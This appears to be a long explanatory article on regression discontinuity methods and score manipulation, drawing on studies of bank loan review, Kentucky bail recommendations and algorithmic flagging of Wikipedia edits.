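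*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) introduced a method that doesn't need a histogram. It calculates the share of cases with scores at or below each value. This share rises faster where cases are more crowded, so its slope measures their density. The analyst estimates the slope on each side of the cutoff and chooses only a bandwidth, whereas McCrary's method also requires a bar width.

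Both methods assume that the density is fairly smooth on each side. Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, proposes a test that assumes less. It takes the same number of cases nearest the cutoff on each side, say 30, and compares how far each group extends from the cutoff. If cases are twice as dense on one side, 30 of them will fit into about half the distance.

An analyst studying loans should run any of these tests on applications, not granted loans. Otherwise, refusals by risk managers would reduce the number of loans on the reviewed side and look like manipulation.

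Passing the test does not prove that RD is valid. McCrary imagines a summer school for pupils who fail an exam. It helps half of them and harms the other half equally, and teachers know whom it helps and whom it harms. They lower the marks of some pupils who narrowly passed and would benefit, and raise the marks of an equal number who narrowly failed and would be harmed. The number of pupils on each side of the cutoff stays the same, so the test detects no manipulation, but RD would show that summer school helps even though its average effect is zero. The same could happen at a bank if officers hid some applications from risk managers and sent others to them for a second opinion.

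RD can also be valid when the data fail the density test. If teachers gave extra marks to randomly chosen pupils who had narrowly failed, there would be too many pupils just above the pass mark, but they would be no different on average from those just below it.

The test may also miss manipulation when there are few cases. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, examined 45 cutoffs from 36 publications and found that in over 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% jump in the number of cases. He recommends that researchers decide in advance how large a jump they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

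### Using the first score entered

If a bank stores every scoring trial, an analyst can use the first score as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects which cases get reviewed but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome at the cutoff. The analyst groups applications by the side of the cutoff where their first score fell, even if an officer later moved them. Suppose a first score on the review side raises the chance of review by 80 percentage points rather than 100, because officers move some applications out of review, and default rates are 2.4 points lower on that side. Dividing 2.4 by 0.8 gives a 3-point reduction in the default rate for compliers, the cases whose review status follows their first score.

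Berg used this method in the mortgage study. In a linear version of his model, the estimated effect of review changed from −3.3 to −2.9 percentage points. One would expect a change in this direction if officers had moved some riskier applications out of review, but most of the estimated benefit remained.

The method assumes that officers did not alter the first entry to get past the cutoff. In the consumer loan study, Berg and colleagues argued that officers had no reason to alter it because they did not know that the bank stored each trial. But an officer who knows roughly what will pass can save time by entering flattering figures at the start. Berg and colleagues also found that loans from officers who had run more trials in the previous three months defaulted more often, and suggested that experienced officers needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted.

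The economists ran McCrary's test on the first ratings and found no significant jump. By Fitzgerald's standard, the result for the period before January 2009 is weak because it is consistent with a range from 28% fewer cases on the failing side to about 60% more. The later result has a narrower range, from 19% fewer to 16% more. The test is also poorly suited to whole-number ratings. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) warns that it is often hard to justify treating a score as continuous.

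The study's published counts allow a simpler check. Before the cutoff moved to 11, when ratings of 11 and 12 both passed, 37% fewer applications had a first rating of 12 than of 11. After the move, the gap was 42%. The ratio of 12s to 11s therefore fell by about 8%. The ratios of 11s to 10s and of 10s to 9s fell by about 7%, although no cutoff ever separated those ratings. This suggests a general shift towards better ratings and gives little sign that officers altered first entries to clear the new cutoff.

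When there is no record of the first score, researchers can sometimes reconstruct it from information that nobody could easily alter. *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent-to-treat effect for regression discontinuity* describes how the economist Joshua Angrist and colleagues re-examined whether smaller classes raise test scores. They used a measure based on pupils' birthdays instead of the numbers schools had reported and, unlike an earlier study, found no effect. They also used later data, so manipulation may not be the only reason for the difference.

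### Dropping the cases nearest the cutoff

Another common remedy is to drop the cases closest to the cutoff, where manipulation is most likely, and extend the fitted lines across the gap. Economists call this a "doughnut hole" design. It assumes that manipulation did not affect the remaining cases and that the trend on each side continues through the gap.

The first assumption is doubtful at the consumer bank. After the cutoff moved to 11, officers ran many extra trials for applications first rated 12, 13 or 14. Dropping ratings 11 and 12 would remove many of the applications they had pushed through, but the applications left at 13 and 14 would still be a selected group, because officers had moved others out of those ratings.

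The second assumption is especially demanding when ratings are whole numbers. In the mortgage study, dropping ratings 5 and 6 would mean drawing one line through ratings 3 and 4 and another through 7 and 8, then extending each by one and a half notches instead of half a notch. With the same limit on how sharply the true curve can bend, the largest possible error would be five times as large.

Gerard and colleagues also object that the result may not describe any real group of cases. It estimates what would happen at the cutoff if nobody could manipulate scores, and the people who actually score near the cutoff may be different.

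### Bounding the effect

Gerard and colleagues instead calculate the range of effects consistent with the data. They assume that some cases always end up on one side of the cutoff, whether they started there or were moved there, while the rest behave as in an ordinary RD. Without the first group, the number of cases would be the same just above and just below the cutoff, so the excess on one side is the size of that group.

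Suppose an analyst finds 1,000 unreviewed and 800 reviewed loans next to the cutoff, with default rates of 5% and 2.5%, and that the bank granted every application. The share of unreviewed loans that would never have gone to review is:

1 − 800/1,000 = 20%

Officers moved at most 200 of the 1,000 unreviewed loans to escape review. The analyst wants the default rate among the other 800, because those are comparable with the reviewed loans, but does not know which loans they are. Since 50 of the 1,000 defaulted, the rate among the 800 could be anywhere from 0%, if all 50 defaults were among the 200, to 6.25%, if all 50 were among the 800.

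The effect of review is therefore between 2.5 − 6.25 = −3.75 percentage points and 2.5 − 0 = +2.5 points. Review may have prevented more defaults than the simple comparison suggests, or it may have increased them.

This range is wide because defaults are rare and the 200 loans could include every one of them. The bounds would show that review reduced defaults only if the excess were no more than 25 of the 1,000 unreviewed loans. A difference of 25 between two counts of about 1,000 could easily arise by chance, so a density test would probably miss enough manipulation to explain the whole result.

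Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the 200 loans were at least as risky as the other 800, the comparable default rate could not exceed 5%, and the effect would lie between −2.5 and +2.5 points. If the 200 were 1.7 times as likely to default as the 800, the ratio found for loans with many trials at the consumer bank's original cutoff, the effect would be about −1.9 points. But officers may choose which applications to move for reasons other than risk. At the consumer bank, they ran more trials for larger loans, which earned them higher fees.

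Bounds can be more informative when the outcome is not a rare event. Gerard and colleagues studied unemployment insurance in Brazil and found clear manipulation at an eligibility cutoff. They could still conclude that taking up the insurance added at least 35 days to the period it covered.

Their method assumes that manipulation goes in only one direction and that the number of other cases changes smoothly through the cutoff. It also needs a score with many values. Applying it directly to the consumer bank's first ratings would count the 42% drop between 11 and 12 as manipulation, although most of that drop existed before the cutoff moved. For scores with few values, *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) first estimates how many cases each score would have had without manipulation. This requires an assumption about the distribution's overall shape that rules out several separate peaks.

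## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a judge decides every bail case. From June 2011, the cutoff determined whether the judge also received advice to be lenient, whereas at the mortgage bank it determined whether a second person joined the decision. The economist Alex Albright estimated in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) that the advice made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cutoff.

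Bail sets the terms on which someone can leave jail before trial. A judge can require payment, known as money bail, or release the defendant without payment, which Albright calls lenient bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Kentucky bans the commercial bondsmen who post bail for defendants in most other states.

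During the period Albright studied, a pretrial officer, who was a court employee, interviewed each defendant and filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals ran from 0 to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. The officer then phoned a judge and reported the risk level but not the score. The judge usually decided within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

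### Predictions and recommendations

The risk level is a prediction of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, compared with other defendants. A recommendation depends on both that prediction and how much risk someone is willing to accept.

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

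The advice was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32%. To match their existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, which it could have done without changing any predictions.

Predictions and recommendations are hard to study separately because organisations often introduce them together. In a study of immigration detention, Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed its release recommendations, but Albright points out that the agency's risk predictions changed at the same time. Kentucky used the same checklist from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, so judges had the same predictions available before and after it introduced recommendations.

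### Three changes at one cutoff

The court records contained risk levels but not scores, so Albright reconstructed the scores from the recorded answers. The data covered about 131,000 initial bail decisions. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff of 14 than just above it. Only 16% of defendants scoring 14 received lenient bail, so the relative difference was about 80%.

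This is a compound cutoff, because moving from 13 to 14 both removes the recommendation and changes the label the judge hears from "moderate" to "high". A simple RD would attribute the whole jump to the recommendation, but judges might well be stricter with "high risk" defendants even if they received no recommendations. Albright cites a 2018 paper by Bo Cowgill that found effects of this kind on criminal proceedings when risk labels changed at a cutoff.

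The defendants differ too, as about 40% of those just below the cutoff had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 60% of those just above it. A short checklist can easily produce such gaps. For example, a defendant with a pending case, a prior misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and a missed court date scores 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13, and a prior felony conviction brings the total to 14.

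The 12.7 points therefore combine the effects of the recommendation, the label and the difference in criminal records. A narrower bandwidth would not separate them, because all three change at the same score.

### Subtracting the earlier jump

The label and the difference in criminal records existed before June 2011, but the recommendation did not. Albright could therefore use a difference in discontinuities, a method pioneered by the economists Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano. The analyst estimates the jump at the same cutoff before and after a policy change, then subtracts the earlier jump from the later one.

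Let the jump be the rate of lenient bail just below 14 minus the rate just above it. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony records. Then:

jump before = L + F

jump after = R + L + F

jump after − jump before = R

Suppose an officer at a benefits agency decides every claim, and the agency's software labels claims amber below a score of 70 and red from 70 upwards. In the first year, officers pay 60% of claims just below 70 and 52% of those just above, a drop of 8 percentage points. In the second year, the software also recommends paying every amber claim. Officers now pay 74% of claims just below the cutoff and still 52% of those just above, a drop of 22 points. The recommendation's effect is 22 − 8 = 14 points.

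In Kentucky, the jump at the cutoff was 6.5 points before the law and 12.7 points after it, and Albright put the difference at 6.2 points. About half of the later jump would have occurred without any recommendation.

Unlike ordinary RD, a difference in discontinuities allows other factors to jump at the cutoff, but assumes their effects stay the same over time. It would fail if judges had started to care more about felony records in June 2011, or if another policy had begun at the same score on the same date.

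Some of the evidence supports this assumption. The gap in felony convictions at the cutoff was nearly identical in the two periods, and lenient bail rates for high-risk defendants hardly changed. But House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and did much more than advise judges. It directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants who reached a judge. Albright removed those offences from the data for both periods.

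Pretrial officers may also have manipulated the scores. They filled in the checklist, and after June 2011 an officer who wanted a defendant to get lenient bail had a new reason to keep the score below 14. Subtracting the earlier jump would not remove bias from manipulation that began with the law. Albright does not report a density test, but the stable gap in felony convictions is some evidence that officers were not moving many defendants across the cutoff.

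The earlier jump is also imprecisely estimated. The state changed the checklist's weights on 18 March 2011, so there are less than twelve weeks of comparable data from before the law and more than two years from after it. High scores were rare, and only 22 defendants in the earlier period scored 18. The 6.2-point estimate is still statistically distinguishable from zero.

### How often judges had used the risk level

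The law also required officers to include the risk level in the phone call, which had previously been optional. If some judges had been deciding without it, the jump at the cutoff before the law would include only part of the label's effect. Subtracting that jump from the later one would then leave the rest of the label's effect mixed in with the effect of the recommendation.

In the benefits example, suppose officers looked at the colour of only 80% of claims in the first year and of all claims in the second. The first year's 8-point jump would then imply a label effect of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points, and the recommendation would account for 22 − 10 = 12 points, not 14.

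Nobody recorded what judges heard on the phone, so Albright estimated it from the other cutoff on the scale, between scores of 5 and 6. The label changes from "low" to "moderate" at this cutoff, but neither group had a recommendation before the law, and both had the same one afterwards. If judges had always used the risk level, the jump at this cutoff should have been the same in both periods.

| Cutoff | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
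|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The earlier jump at the lower cutoff was 80% of the later one (7.9 ÷ 9.9), so Albright concluded that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. The estimate at the upper cutoff therefore includes the remaining 20% of the label's effect:

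R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The data give only a range for L. The earlier jump at the upper cutoff was 6.5 points, which equals 0.8 × L + F. Albright assumed that neither a "high" label nor a felony record would make judges more lenient, so neither L nor F can be negative. If felony records had no effect, L would be 8.1 points and R would be 4.6. If the label had no effect, R would be 6.2. Dividing these values of R by 16%, the share of defendants who received lenient bail at a score of 14, gives the headline increase of 30% to 40%. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), reported a 50% increase for these marginal cases.

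The 80% figure assumes that judges used the risk level equally often at both cutoffs, and that those who had not been using it responded to it like the others once they heard it. It also assumes that the recommendation had the same effect on either side of the lower cutoff. If judges followed the recommendation more readily for "low risk" defendants than for "moderate risk" ones, part of the 9.9-point jump would be due to the recommendation. Judges would then have used the levels in more than 80% of cases before the law, and R would be closer to 6.2.

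Sampling error in the jumps is a bigger worry. The range from 4.6 to 6.2 reflects only uncertainty about the label's effect. The 2.0-point difference at the lower cutoff is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so judges may have used the risk level every time. But a confidence interval that includes zero and is roughly centred on 2.0 must also reach about 4.0, and a difference that large would mean that judges used the risk level in only about 60% of cases. The lower limit for R would then fall from 4.6 points to about 2, and it would reach zero if judges used the risk level in about 50% of cases.

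### Defendants whose risk was obvious

Albright therefore tried an approach that did not depend on the 80% figure. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour charge and a risk score of zero. These defendants had no convictions, no pending case and no missed court dates, so a judge would have known they were low risk without hearing the label. If the law had worked only by making judges consider risk levels, it should have made little difference to these defendants.

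Their rate of lenient bail had been 66%, and it rose by about 15 percentage points compared with the change for high-risk defendants. Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, the rate also rose by about 15 points by the same comparison, from a base of 31%. It rose by between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

These are difference-in-differences estimates, like Berg's check on the mortgage rule, so they cover defendants far from the cutoff but assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption is harder to accept when one group has no record and faces minor charges and the other has long records. The 15 points would also include the effect of any other part of the law that made judges more lenient towards minor offenders in particular. Albright found no sign of diverging trends before the law, but could check only a few months.

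The estimate at a score of 13 depends on the method. Difference-in-differences gives 10.1 points, while the difference in discontinuities gives 6.2. The first method uses all high-risk defendants as its comparison group. The second compares fitted lines at the cutoff and relies heavily on the small sample from before the law.

### New information or less blame

Albright's model weighs two costs to a judge. Money bail may keep someone in jail unnecessarily. Lenient bail may bring public criticism if the defendant misses court or faces a new arrest. The judge grants lenient bail when:

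chance of misconduct × blame < chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose that money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge gives detention a weight of 1 and blame for misconduct a weight of 4. The judge will grant lenient bail if the chance of misconduct is below 12.5%. If a recommendation halves the blame, the limit rises to 25%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20% would then switch from money bail to lenient bail without changing that forecast.

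Kentucky judges could already hear the risk level, so a recommendation that only conveyed a prediction should have had no effect. Albright therefore considers the results consistent with the recommendation reducing the blame judges face. A judge whose released defendant commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended release. Going against advice can also bring blame. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

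The data are good evidence that the recommendation did more than repeat the risk level. They are weaker evidence that blame explains judges' leniency, because the recommendation may also have given judges new information. Judges heard "moderate" without a probability, so a judge who had assumed that moderate-risk defendants often reoffended might have taken the recommendation as a sign that they were safer. This is less likely to be the full explanation because judges became more lenient by a similar amount toward obviously low-risk defendants, about whom they had little to learn.

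Judges may also have followed the advice out of respect for the legislature, whether or not anyone would have blamed them for overriding it. Or they may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for overriding, although the reason could be as short as two words. Either would produce the same jump at the cutoff. Albright's wording has become more cautious. Albright wrote of "reputational cover" in the 2024 draft and of reduced liability in the April 2025 version, but the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website now describes the results as consistent with "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort of overriding as well as blame.

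Judges' behavior around elections is more direct evidence that they worry about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards. The software's predictions were presumably no more informative in those weeks, but a bad release could do a judge more political damage. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a qualitative study of four large American criminal courts, also found that political and legal pressures shaped how judges used risk scores. Neither study shows that fear of blame explains the change in Kentucky, where the recommendations were to release.

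A court could test whether judges follow recommendations to avoid blame by randomly varying whether the recommendation appears in the public record. Judges would see the recommendation in every case, but could use it to defend themselves only when the public could see it too. If public recommendations changed decisions much more than private ones, that would support the blame explanation.

### Whether the decisions were better

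Albright measured whether judges required money bail, but not whether those decisions were right. At the cutoff, the recommendation led to lenient bail for about five or six more defendants in every 100. Some of them may have avoided an unnecessary stay in jail, and others may have missed court or committed a crime. Comparing misconduct rates among released defendants on either side of the cutoff would not show whether the added leniency was right, because misconduct before trial is a selected outcome, observed only for defendants who are released.

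More lenient bail does not necessarily mean fewer people in jail, because some defendants would have paid money bail and gone home anyway. In Kentucky, if a defendant has not paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the terms. According to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, even though the risk tools clearly recommended less incarceration for many defendants, and judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

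After the law, Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for lenient bail in about 71% of cases just below the cutoff. This estimate comes from adding the 12.7-point jump to the 16% rate at a score of 14, which implies that about 29% of these defendants received lenient bail. The jump does not show whether the overrides were wise.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023 working paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined a bail system in which the recommendation could also be to detain. The study covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a 6 always came with a recommendation to detain. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

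This is also a compound cutoff, because the score that judges saw rose from 5 to 6 at the same point. The city had been issuing recommendations since the mid-2000s, and the study's data don't cover any period before then, so the economists could not subtract an earlier jump as Albright did. The 14 points therefore combine the effect of the recommendation with the effect of seeing a higher score. Judges still overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

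Angelova and colleagues tested whether those overrides improved decisions by using the court's near-random assignment of judges to cases instead of the cutoff. Some judges released almost everyone with a low enough score, which helped the economists estimate how often defendants detained by other judges would have committed misconduct. They then compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. About 90% of judges did worse than the rule, and the misconduct rate among the defendants they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the software lacked. Because every judge in the study received recommendations, the comparison cannot show whether the recommendations improved or worsened judges' decisions.

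## Flags on suspect Wikipedia edits

Volunteer moderators on Wikipedia check recent changes to articles and reverse the bad ones. Unlike the Kentucky judges, who had to decide every bail case with or without a recommendation, they don't have to look at any particular edit. Software flags the edits most likely to be damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) uses the cutoffs for these flags to estimate how much a flag raises the chance that someone will reverse an edit.

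A flag can lead a moderator to read an edit they would otherwise have skipped, which adds human review. It can also persuade a moderator already reading the edit that it is bad, as a recommendation would. The jump at the cutoff measures both effects together.

The study covers 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. A machine-learning model called ORES gave each edit a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the edit was damaging. A tool called RCFilters then marked edits in the list of recent changes as yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging"). The list also showed whether the editor had an account and a user page (a profile).

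The first cutoffs were 0.16, 0.75 and 0.94, according to *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters*, a 2016 record of the developers' discussions on Wikimedia Phabricator. About 15% of the edits above the lowest cutoff were damaging, and they included 91% of all damaging edits. Of the edits above the highest cutoff, 90% were damaging, but they included only 8% of all damaging edits. The cutoffs later varied between Wikipedia editions and over time.

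### The jumps at three cutoffs

For each cutoff, TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits with scores within 0.03 of it, leaving out edits made by bots. They counted an edit as reversed if someone other than its author restored an earlier version of the page within 48 hours. Their regression was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d + τ × F + c × d × F

Here p is the chance of reversal, d is the score minus the cutoff, and F is 1 for edits past the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The starting level, a, differs between language editions. The slope is b below the cutoff and b + c above it. The jump is τ, in log odds. At the lowest cutoff τ was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of reversal by about 3.4 (e to the power 1.23).

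The reversal rates below are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, while the numbers of edits cover all 23 editions.

| Cutoff | Edits within 0.03 | Reversed just below | Reversed just above | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 14.2 million | 5.6% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Likely damaging | 2.3 million | 25% | 47% | 2.7 |
| Very likely damaging | 0.4 million | 73% | 80% | 1.5 |

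Manipulation is much less of a worry here than with the bank's loan officers. Moderators cannot change an edit's score. A vandal could use ORES's public interface to test different wordings and find one that scored just below a cutoff, but that would take a lot of effort for little reward. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, point out that an edit without a flag still has to get past Wikipedia's other checks. They also tested for jumps in features fixed before the flag appeared, such as the edit's length and number of external links, and found none.

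In some language editions, bots reversed edits that scored above the highest cutoff. This makes it a compound cutoff, and bots may account for part of the rise from 73% to 80%.

### When only some moderators see the flag

Nobody knows what share of moderators saw the flags. TeBlunthuis and colleagues write that volunteers had to switch RCFilters on, and that it showed only orange and red flags by default. But Wang and Zhu report that the filters had been on by default since August 2018, and MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/FAQ* also describes highlighting as on by default, with a way to opt out. Some moderators used other tools, such as Huggle, which ranks edits by its own estimate of risk.

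The jump is therefore the effect of crossing the cutoff given the tools that moderators were using. The effect of showing the flag to someone who then checks the edit is probably larger. In an ordinary fuzzy design, the analyst would divide the jump by the change in the probability of treatment, but nobody recorded who looked at which edit. Dividing by the share of moderators who used flags would not work either, because one moderator is enough to reverse an edit. If one moderator in ten used the flags and they checked every orange edit, the flags would affect nearly all orange edits.

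Flags may also redirect moderators' attention without increasing the total number of reversals. Suppose that without flags, moderators would reverse about 11% of edits on both sides of the lowest cutoff. With flags, moderators spend more time on edits just above the cutoff and less on those just below, and the rates become 17% and 5.6%. The jump is more than 11 percentage points, but moderators are reversing about as many edits as before. An RD analysis would wrongly show a large increase in reversals, because it assumes that flagging one edit doesn't affect what happens to the others.

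Comparing reversal rates before and after the flags were introduced could have shown whether the total rose. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried something similar in preliminary work, but reversal rates varied too much over time for them to measure a change.

### A much smaller estimate

Wang and Zhu applied nearly the same design to 17 of the 23 editions in 2019 and 2020 and found far smaller effects. A flag multiplied the odds of reversal by 1.02 at the lowest cutoff, 1.03 at the middle one and 1.20 at the highest. Given the rates in the table, the two lower flags would each add less than one percentage point. The red flag added about three points.

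They present this result as support for the earlier study, and Hill says in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a 2026 post on his blog copyrighteous, that they replicated much of it. Both studies found that flags increase reversals, but an increase from 5.6% to 17% would suggest that flags have much more influence than an increase from 5.6% to 5.7% would.

The difference could come from errors in either analysis. TeBlunthuis and colleagues worked out which cutoff applied at the time of each edit. Wang and Zhu mention that cutoffs differed between editions but not that they changed over time. If they missed those changes, they would have put some edits on the wrong side of the cutoff, making the jump look smaller.

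TeBlunthuis and colleagues sampled up to 5,000 edits from each combination of language edition, type of editor and outcome, so small editions made up a much larger share of the sample than of Wikipedia as a whole. The researchers used weights to correct for this. Their overall estimate at the lowest cutoff was a 3.4-fold increase in the odds. Wang and Zhu found a similar increase at that cutoff, 3.5-fold, in small editions but none in medium and large editions. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the large jumps at the two lower cutoffs will remain in doubt until someone reconciles the two analyses.

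### Reversals that a third person undoes

More reversals are an improvement only if moderators are removing bad edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had no independent judgement of each edit, so they counted how often a reversal was undone by someone other than the original editor or the moderator who made it. An undone reversal suggests that the moderator made a mistake.

For edits by unregistered editors, the share of reversals that a third person undid fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" cutoff, and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the "very likely damaging" cutoff. The first fall is especially uncertain, because the interval for the odds excludes zero effect but the interval for the percentage-point change runs from a fall of 0.55 to a rise of 0.27. The share did not clearly change at the lowest cutoff, or at any cutoff for registered editors without a user page.

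TeBlunthuis and colleagues took these falls as evidence that flags lower the false positive rate, which is the chance that moderators reverse a good edit. But undone reversals are a selected outcome, seen only for edits that moderators reversed, and the flag changes which edits those are. At the "likely damaging" cutoff, the numbers per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors were:

| | Just below | Just above |
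|---|---|---|
| Edits reversed | 335 | 502 |
| Share of reversals undone | 3.08% | 2.81% |
| Reversals undone | 10.3 | 14.1 |

The share of reversals that a third person undid fell, but the number undone rose by more than a third. Under the continuity assumption, good edits are equally common just above and just below the cutoff. If undone reversals are a reliable guide to mistakes, an unregistered editor's good edit was more likely to be reversed if it was flagged. The flags may still have helped moderators choose well, because only about 2.3% of the extra 167 reversals were undone. At the highest cutoff, where there were fewer extra reversals, the number undone barely changed.

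The third person may also see the flag and be less willing to defend a flagged edit. Suppose 6% of reversals on each side of the cutoff are mistakes. If the third person undoes 51% of those mistakes below the cutoff and 47% above it, the measure falls from about 3.1% to 2.8% even though moderators are no more accurate.

Many mistaken reversals probably go unnoticed. About 15% of edits above the lowest cutoff on English Wikipedia are damaging. Edits just past that cutoff have the lowest scores in this group, so fewer than 15% of them should be damaging, but moderators in the study reversed an estimated 17%. If so, at least two of every 17 reversals, or about 12%, removed an edit that was not damaging. Across the 23 editions, a third person undid only about 4% of reversals near this cutoff. The comparison is rough because the 15% comes from tests of the model rather than from the study's data,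 and moderators sometimes have good reasons to reverse an edit that isn't damaging.

Counting undone reversals also misses damaging edits that moderators left in place. A blind audit like the one suggested for the benefits agency would catch both kinds of error. Wikipedia already had much of what such an audit would need, because the volunteers who labelled ORES's training data used a screen that hid information about each edit's author.

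### Registered and unregistered editors

Moderators often treat edits from people without accounts as suspicious. To test whether flags made moderators rely less on such clues, TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated the jump separately for editors with and without accounts.

| Editor | Reversal rate at "maybe damaging" | Reversal rate at "likely damaging" |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 13.5% to 19.2% | 33.5% to 50.2% |
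| Registered | 4.6% to 14.3% | 15.5% to 44.5% |

The flags had a larger effect on registered editors than on unregistered ones at both cutoffs. At "likely damaging", the gap in how often the two groups' edits were reversed shrank from 18 points to about 6. Moderators reversed many more edits by registered editors and did not become more lenient towards unregistered ones. Hill's explanation on copyrighteous is that moderators were already watching unregistered editors closely, so flags were most useful for finding damage by people they would otherwise have trusted.

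ORES was biased against unregistered editors, often overestimating the risk that their edits were damaging. This bias could have helped produce the result TeBlunthuis and colleagues found, although they argue that it would have pushed the result in the opposite direction. If an unregistered editor's edit is less likely to be damaging than a registered editor's edit with the same score, a moderator who checks both after seeing a flag has less reason to reverse the unregistered editor's. The reversal rates below the cutoff are stronger evidence that moderators were more suspicious of unregistered editors. Moderators reversed unregistered editors' unflagged edits two to three times as often as registered editors', even though the score probably overstated the risk of the unregistered editors' edits.

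The overall estimate at the lowest cutoff is also hard to reconcile with these estimates. It is a jump of more than 11 points, but the table gives jumps of 5.7 points for unregistered editors and 9.7 for registered ones. The overall jump should lie between those two unless the mix of editors changes abruptly at the cutoff. The regression may fit poorly there.

Wang and Zhu found a larger effect on registered editors than on unregistered ones only at the lowest cutoff. That difference came from small Wikipedia editions. In medium-sized editions the effect was larger on unregistered editors, and in large editions they could not detect a difference.

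At the highest cutoff, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, though bots may have influenced this result. At the lowest cutoff, the pattern for user pages was the opposite of the pattern for registration. Among registered editors without a user page, who are often newcomers, the flag raised the reversal rate from 5.6% to 18.1%. Among registered editors with a user page, the rate rose only from 4.0% to 7.4%. A flag may confirm a moderator's doubts about a newcomer, or moderators may not have paid much attention to user pages before an edit was flagged. At the upper cutoffs, the researchers could not detect a difference between the two groups. Only 687 edits near the highest cutoff came from editors with a user page.

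RD estimates the effect of a flag within each group. It does not show that having an account or a user page causes the difference between groups, because the people and their edits differ in other ways.

English Wikipedia now shows edits by unregistered editors under names such as "~2025-01234-78" instead of an IP address (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Moderators can still tell that the editor has no permanent account.

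### Why the position of the cutoff matters

In the original study, the middle flag raised the reversal rate by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the lowest flag and 7 for the highest (red) flag. One reason is that some flags had less room to raise the rate than others. Moderators were already reversing 73% of edits just below the highest cutoff, so the red flag could add at most 27 points. Most edits just above the lowest cutoff were harmless, so moderators who checked them would often have left them alone.

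The change a moderator would see also differed between cutoffs. With the default settings that TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe, a moderator would see no yellow flags, so an edit crossing the middle cutoff would go from no flag to an orange one. At the highest cutoff, the flag would only change from orange to red.

Wang and Zhu also found that the effect depended on the cutoff, but their cutoffs ranked differently. The highest flag had the largest effect overall and in large Wikipedia editions, while the lowest had the largest effect in small ones. The two lower flags had larger effects on articles with few active editors, perhaps because fewer people were already watching them.

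In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments moderated by a system that used no human reviewer at its cutoffs. The software hid comments above one score, and above a higher score it deleted them and warned the author. The researchers used a fuzzy design because other systems and user reports could also affect whether a comment was hidden or deleted. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the same users, while hiding comments had no detectable effect. This difference is hard to interpret, because deletion may be a stronger measure, or people who write worse comments may respond more to any penalty.

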